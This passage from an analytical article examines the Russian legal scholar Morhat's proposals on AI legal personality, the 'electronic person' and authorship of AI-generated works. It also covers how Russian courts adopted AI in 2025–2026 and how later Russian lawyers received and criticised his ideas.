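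His reasons are the need to resolve disputes about robots, the flexibility of the company form and the danger of understated autonomy. These explain why someone might want a new status for a delivery robot that damages property, but not why a court's own software needs one when a human judge approves every decision and the state can answer for the court's mistakes. The third review recommended publication without returning to the question.

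### Russian courts in 2025 and 2026

Russian courts have since adopted AI quickly, mostly to help judges and their staff. According to the news site www1.ru, Momotov, as chairman of the Council of Judges, said in May 2025 that a third of courts had begun to introduce it. He limited its role to technical help and left decisions to the judge. Chudesenko wrote in an article published the same year that no use of AI in the Russian judicial system had yet been observed. That is hard to reconcile with Momotov's figure or with the drafting and checking tools he had described in 2023.

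AI Atlas' *Russia* (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, describes how Russian courts are using AI. Ten regions are testing a system called UNICA-AI, which in St Petersburg transcribes hearings and can cut the time spent on the record from about an hour to 15 or 20 minutes. Courts in the Amur region use one tool to extract data from offence reports and another to register cases and draft some documents. Judges in Moscow have used AI for routine orders and summonses, and the Vologda Regional Court has reportedly used it to draft judicial decisions.

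Morhat recommended broadly this order, with standard documents first, but drafting decisions goes beyond clerical help. The courts have so far accepted the practice. In March 2026 two police officers convicted of bribery argued that AI had generated parts of the judgment against them. The Fourth Cassation Court found no evidence of "robotised justice" and held that the law does not forbid technical tools in drafting, provided the court itself makes the decision. However, defendants see only the finished text, so they cannot easily show how much thought the judge gave it.

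The rules for litigants have moved closer to Morhat's proposals. In May 2026 the Supreme Court instructed parties in civil cases to disclose when they had used AI to obtain evidence. This is weaker than the duty to verify that he proposed, but it alerts the judge. In the same month the Arbitrazh Court of the West Siberian District, a court at the same level as Morhat's, fined a company 50,000 roubles for citing non-existent or misrepresented judgments. It rejected reliance on AI as a defence and treated the conduct as contempt, which did not require the new legislation he had called for.

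In his September article, he also proposed collecting statistics on AI disputes and treating them as a separate category, to make the case law more uniform. In May 2026, the Supreme Court announced a nationwide review of such cases, covering AI-generated evidence and challenges to judgments allegedly written with AI. No documented evidence links the review or the disclosure rule to his articles.

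Independent supervision remains a proposal. According to www1.ru's *AI may be allowed in Russian courts* (2026), Elena Avakyan, an adviser to the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, called in June 2026 for public and professional control over how developers train court systems, including the choice of model examples. She would allow only closed systems built for specific tasks. The control she proposes would start before a system reached a courtroom, earlier than Morhat's outside review of evidence. It would also address the question his 2018 article raised about who chooses the judgments a machine learns from.

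Russia's national AI strategy runs against the idea of legal personality for AI. It requires responsibility for the use and results of AI to remain in all cases with a person or an existing kind of legal entity. Under that principle, a court can hold a bank liable for its automated calls or a company liable for its invented citations, but it cannot hold an AI system liable as an "electronic person".

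## How Russian lawyers have received his work

Grebennikov, the first to review Morhat's books in a law journal, praised them warmly. He wrote in *Lex Russica* in August 2018 that Morhat was the only person in Russia who had written books on AI and law, and that his 2017 and 2018 publications were the best available in Russian. He also credited Morhat with the first Russian theory of AI's place in the law.

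Grebennikov also found faults in the two 2018 monographs. They gave few examples from court practice and left out the definition of AI in Nevada's 2011 legislation on autonomous vehicles, which was roughly the use of computers to make a machine copy human behaviour. That definition takes one line, while Morhat's lists eight groups of abilities. The fault Grebennikov called serious was that Morhat had convinced his readers that new legislation was overdue without telling them what it should contain, or whether the Civil Code needed rules on legal personality.

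Morhat published his draft amendments that November. They included concrete wording on who owns what AI creates, but none on legal personality. The review may not have prompted them, since Morhat presented them as the outcome of a larger study and may already have been working on them.

Alexander Evdokimov reviewed the 2017 book in a separate article, *A little bit about artificial intelligence* (2018), in the bulletin of the Moscow City Pedagogical University. Evdokimov has a doctorate in technical sciences and a PhD in cultural studies, and belongs to the oil and gas section of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences. The book therefore had a reader outside law, but his review is weak evidence of its standing among lawyers.

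Two early reviews can show that people noticed the books, but not that the books had a lasting influence. With no other books on the subject in Russian, Morhat's could easily be the best, although Grebennikov also compared his work with professional articles. Grebennikov was not entirely detached, since he attributed the books' quality to the scholarly school that Morhat shared with his adviser Ponkin, which he called very strong. *Lex Russica* is also the journal of the Kutafin university, where Morhat was teaching by November. Still, Grebennikov's criticisms are specific enough to suggest that he read the books closely.

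Russian lawyers had proposed a legal status that varied with a machine's function a year before Morhat's first book. Irina Filipova and Vadim Koroteev (2023), in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2016 bill known as the Grishin law, after the technology investor Dmitry Grishin, which divided robots into two types. Most would remain a special form of property, with some rules borrowed from those on animals. A "robot-agent", which its owner had assigned to take part in commerce, would hold its own property, answer for its debts and in some cases appear in court. Parliament never adopted the bill. Morhat's "AI unit" is broader in one respect, because it includes programs that are not part of a robot, which the bill excluded.

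### What later authors took from him

Filipova and Koroteev draw most fully on Morhat's ideas. They sort proposals for AI personality into three groups: a status like a human's, one like a company's, and "gradient" personality, in which the law grants a limited set of rights for particular purposes. They cite two of his 2018 articles in support of several different positions.

They cite Morhat against a human-like status for AI because he argues that legally significant decisions must rest on a person's own moral choice, which a programmed system cannot make. They then place his electronic person in the gradient group and report that he defines it as a "technical-legal image" that embodies the specific personality of an AI system. It is partly a legal fiction, like a company, which means the law treats it as true because doing so is useful. This definition does not require Morhat to claim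 that a machine resembles a person. It also says that an electronic person differs with the system's purpose and capabilities, which is the core of his idea of multimodal personality.

Filipova and Koroteev consider electronic persons premature, at least until someone builds "strong" AI with abilities comparable to a human's. They prefer to list AI systems among the objects of civil rights and to treat some of them as "electronic agents", which could perform certain legal acts while a human remained responsible. They also cite Morhat for the idea that the law could view AI systems as agents. So they reject his best-known proposal for now but keep something close to his view that status should depend on function. It is unclear how much of this comes from him, since they take the term "gradient" from Diana Mocanu, a researcher at Leuven, and the division into objects and agents was already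 in the Grishin bill.

In *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law* (2025), Alexander Rybin, a postgraduate at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, quotes the opening words of Morhat's definition of AI but leaves out the groups of abilities. He uses the quotation to support his own view that AI falls between the objects and the subjects of law.

Rybin criticizes Ponkin and Redkina's definition much more harshly. He objects that it has too many technical terms, repeats the same feature under different names, and describes AI without identifying what matters to a lawyer. He agrees with E. V. Evteeva that a long list of criteria will soon be out of date and requires knowledge that lawyers usually lack. Most of these complaints apply equally to Morhat's full definition, which shares much of the vocabulary. However, Ponkin and Redkina partly explain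 "homologation", a term Morhat left unexplained. In their definition, it includes developing common protocols that let a system's parts communicate with each other and with other AI systems.

*AI through the Prism of Its Legal Personality* (Yapryntsev, Khmelevskoi and Kalashnikov, 2025) cites Morhat's 2017 book for a list of cognitive abilities, such as recognising patterns, understanding languages and reasoning. It does not use the concepts of the AI unit or the electronic person, and it sets out its own criteria for discussing legal personality: systematicity, autonomy, cognitive independence, self-learning and adaptability.

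Kuznetsov, who was a student when he published his article, adopts the word "unit" and proposes an electronic person that would own the copyright in its works. This goes well beyond Morhat's draft, which gave the machine no rights. Kuznetsov cites Morhat only for the remark that the ownership of such works is topical but little studied. The title of the article he cites lists author, co-author, hired worker and tool as possible roles for the AI unit, but Kuznetsov does not discuss them.

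The term "AI unit" does not seem to have become standard. Kuznetsov and Rybin, writing six and seven years after Morhat's main publications, both explain it in brackets. Filipova and Koroteev write "AI system" even when they report his definition of an electronic person.

Dmitry Chernousov, a Moscow magistrate and postgraduate, does not cite Morhat among the 32 references in *Artificial intelligence: the first steps to subjectivity in law* (2022). The paper covers both AI personality and the ownership of AI-generated works. Chernousov considers whether the rights should go to a program's creator, owner or user, much as Morhat had done.

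Five later works cite Morhat, including the article on judicial discretion that quotes him. They show that he is a familiar source in the Russian debate on AI personality, particularly on the electronic person, but not that he leads it, and several of their authors were students or postgraduates. A later dissertation that used his work would be stronger evidence, but none is documented. Only a dated count from a citation index could show how often Russian lawyers cite him overall.

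### The objection from will

Morhat's definition emphasizes autonomy, but Rybin argues that legal personality does not require it. An adult whom a court has declared incapable may depend entirely on a guardian and is still a person in law. The example is correct, but it is a limited objection. Even though people have legal personality whether or not they are autonomous, autonomy could still be a reason to extend some form of it to a machine.

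Uvarkin has a more serious objection, which applies to AI personality in general. He argues that the debate confuses two kinds of autonomy. An AI system is autonomous in that it carries out an algorithm without help, while a person has autonomy of will, which Kant described as the will's capacity to be a law to itself. A person forms purposes, chooses between competing wishes and can knowingly disobey. In Uvarkin's view, only a being with autonomy of will can be a subject of law. Better technology alone would not answer his objection, because he already accepts that AI systems can match the results of human thinking.

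Morhat could accept most of this, since he makes a similar point about moral choice. He would reply that legal personhood is a fiction, since the law treats a company as a person even though it has no mind. But Filipova and Koroteev point out that people make a company's decisions, and on their account an electronic person would be controlled separately from its developer, owner and operator. No person would then be making its decisions. Morhat's discussion of machines as authors leaves the same problem unanswered.

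The law has not always required a legal subject to have a will. Rybin mentions medieval courts that put pigs and bees on trial, and a river in New Zealand that became a legal person in 2017. These cases show that legislators can give almost anything a legal status, but they are less useful for deciding whether legislators should. Humans also have to speak for the river.

Rybin also objects that new categories such as the electronic person do not always fit Russian legal tradition. He prefers a "quasi-subject", which has some elements of legal personality without being a full person, and he models it on the Roman slave. Roman law treated a slave as property but let the slave manage a fund called a *peculium* and make contracts with it. If a deal went wrong, the other party could sue the master, whose liability was limited to the value of the fund.

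Unlike the electronic person in Morhat's 2024 article, a quasi-subject of this kind would come with a fund to pay for damage and a human to sue. The drawback is that liability is limited, so an owner could put very little into the fund and leave the injured party with the rest of the loss. A legislator would have to set a minimum for the fund or drop the limit.

### Russian law and his proposals

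Russian law treats AI systems as objects, which cannot hold rights. According to Filipova and Koroteev, a robot is a thing, like any other machine, and a purely virtual system has to qualify as a computer program to receive effective protection. Morhat's 2018 draft would not have given AI systems legal personality, so current law is consistent with his legislative advice on that point, but not with the electronic person he described elsewhere. The national AI strategy's rule on responsibility is another obstacle to recognizing AI systems as electronic persons.

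In October 2019, eleven months after Morhat proposed adding a definition of AI to the information law, a presidential decree approved the AI strategy, which used a different definition. It defined AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieve results in specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. A federal law of April 2020 on an AI experiment in Moscow repeated this definition, and Rybin considers it something of a standard in later legislation.

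The official definition resembles Morhat's draft in describing a complex of technology that imitates human thought. But Ponkin and Redkina also wrote of reproducing cognitive functions, and no document links the decree to Morhat. The differences are larger than the similarity, since the official definition does not require autonomy, a human-computer interface or creative activity, and a system qualifies mainly by its results. By the time Kuznetsov quoted the strategy in 2024, the definition no longer mentioned self-learning either, which was the only requirement in Morhat's draft that a chatbot might have failed.

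Russian law still requires a work to have a human author. Chernousov concluded in 2022 that Russian copyright had no basis for protecting a work whose supposed author or co-author was a program. The draft of November 2018 would usually have given ownership of such a work to the program's producer or licensee. V. Vitko, whom Kuznetsov cites, gives a reason to reject that rule, arguing that a machine's activity involves no creativity and its products are therefore not subject to copyright. Kuznetsov answers that human artists also build on earlier work, as baroque architects did on the Renaissance. His answer shows that borrowing is compatible with creativity, but it doesn't show that a machine is creative.

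Morhat's draft avoids part of Vitko's objection by giving someone the rights without naming an author. But it would amend an article of the Code on the results of intellectual activity, and if the machine's activity is not intellectual and no human contributed much, there may be no such result to own. To avoid the whole objection, Morhat would have needed to create a separate right for machine-made products or explain why investment in a system deserves the same protection as creative work.

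Courts can also find an owner without any new rule by looking harder for a human contribution. Chernousov describes a 2019 case in which a Shenzhen court protected an article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter program. The court held that the development team's choices of data, trigger conditions, template and style were intellectual activity. A Russian court that reasoned this way could protect many of the works Morhat classed as autonomous, though it would have to decide how remote from the finished text a human choice can be and still count.

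Chernousov would test the economic effect before changing the law, for example with a separate register of works created with or by AI. Legal scholars were still looking for a model in October 2025. That month, E. V. Gyulbasarova (2025) rejected the idea of making AI-created objects a separate category of civil-law object, like digital rights in the Civil Code. No documented bill from 2025 or 2026 would enact Morhat's amendments to Article 1228, and there is no documented evidence that his work shaped the present rules on personality or authorship.
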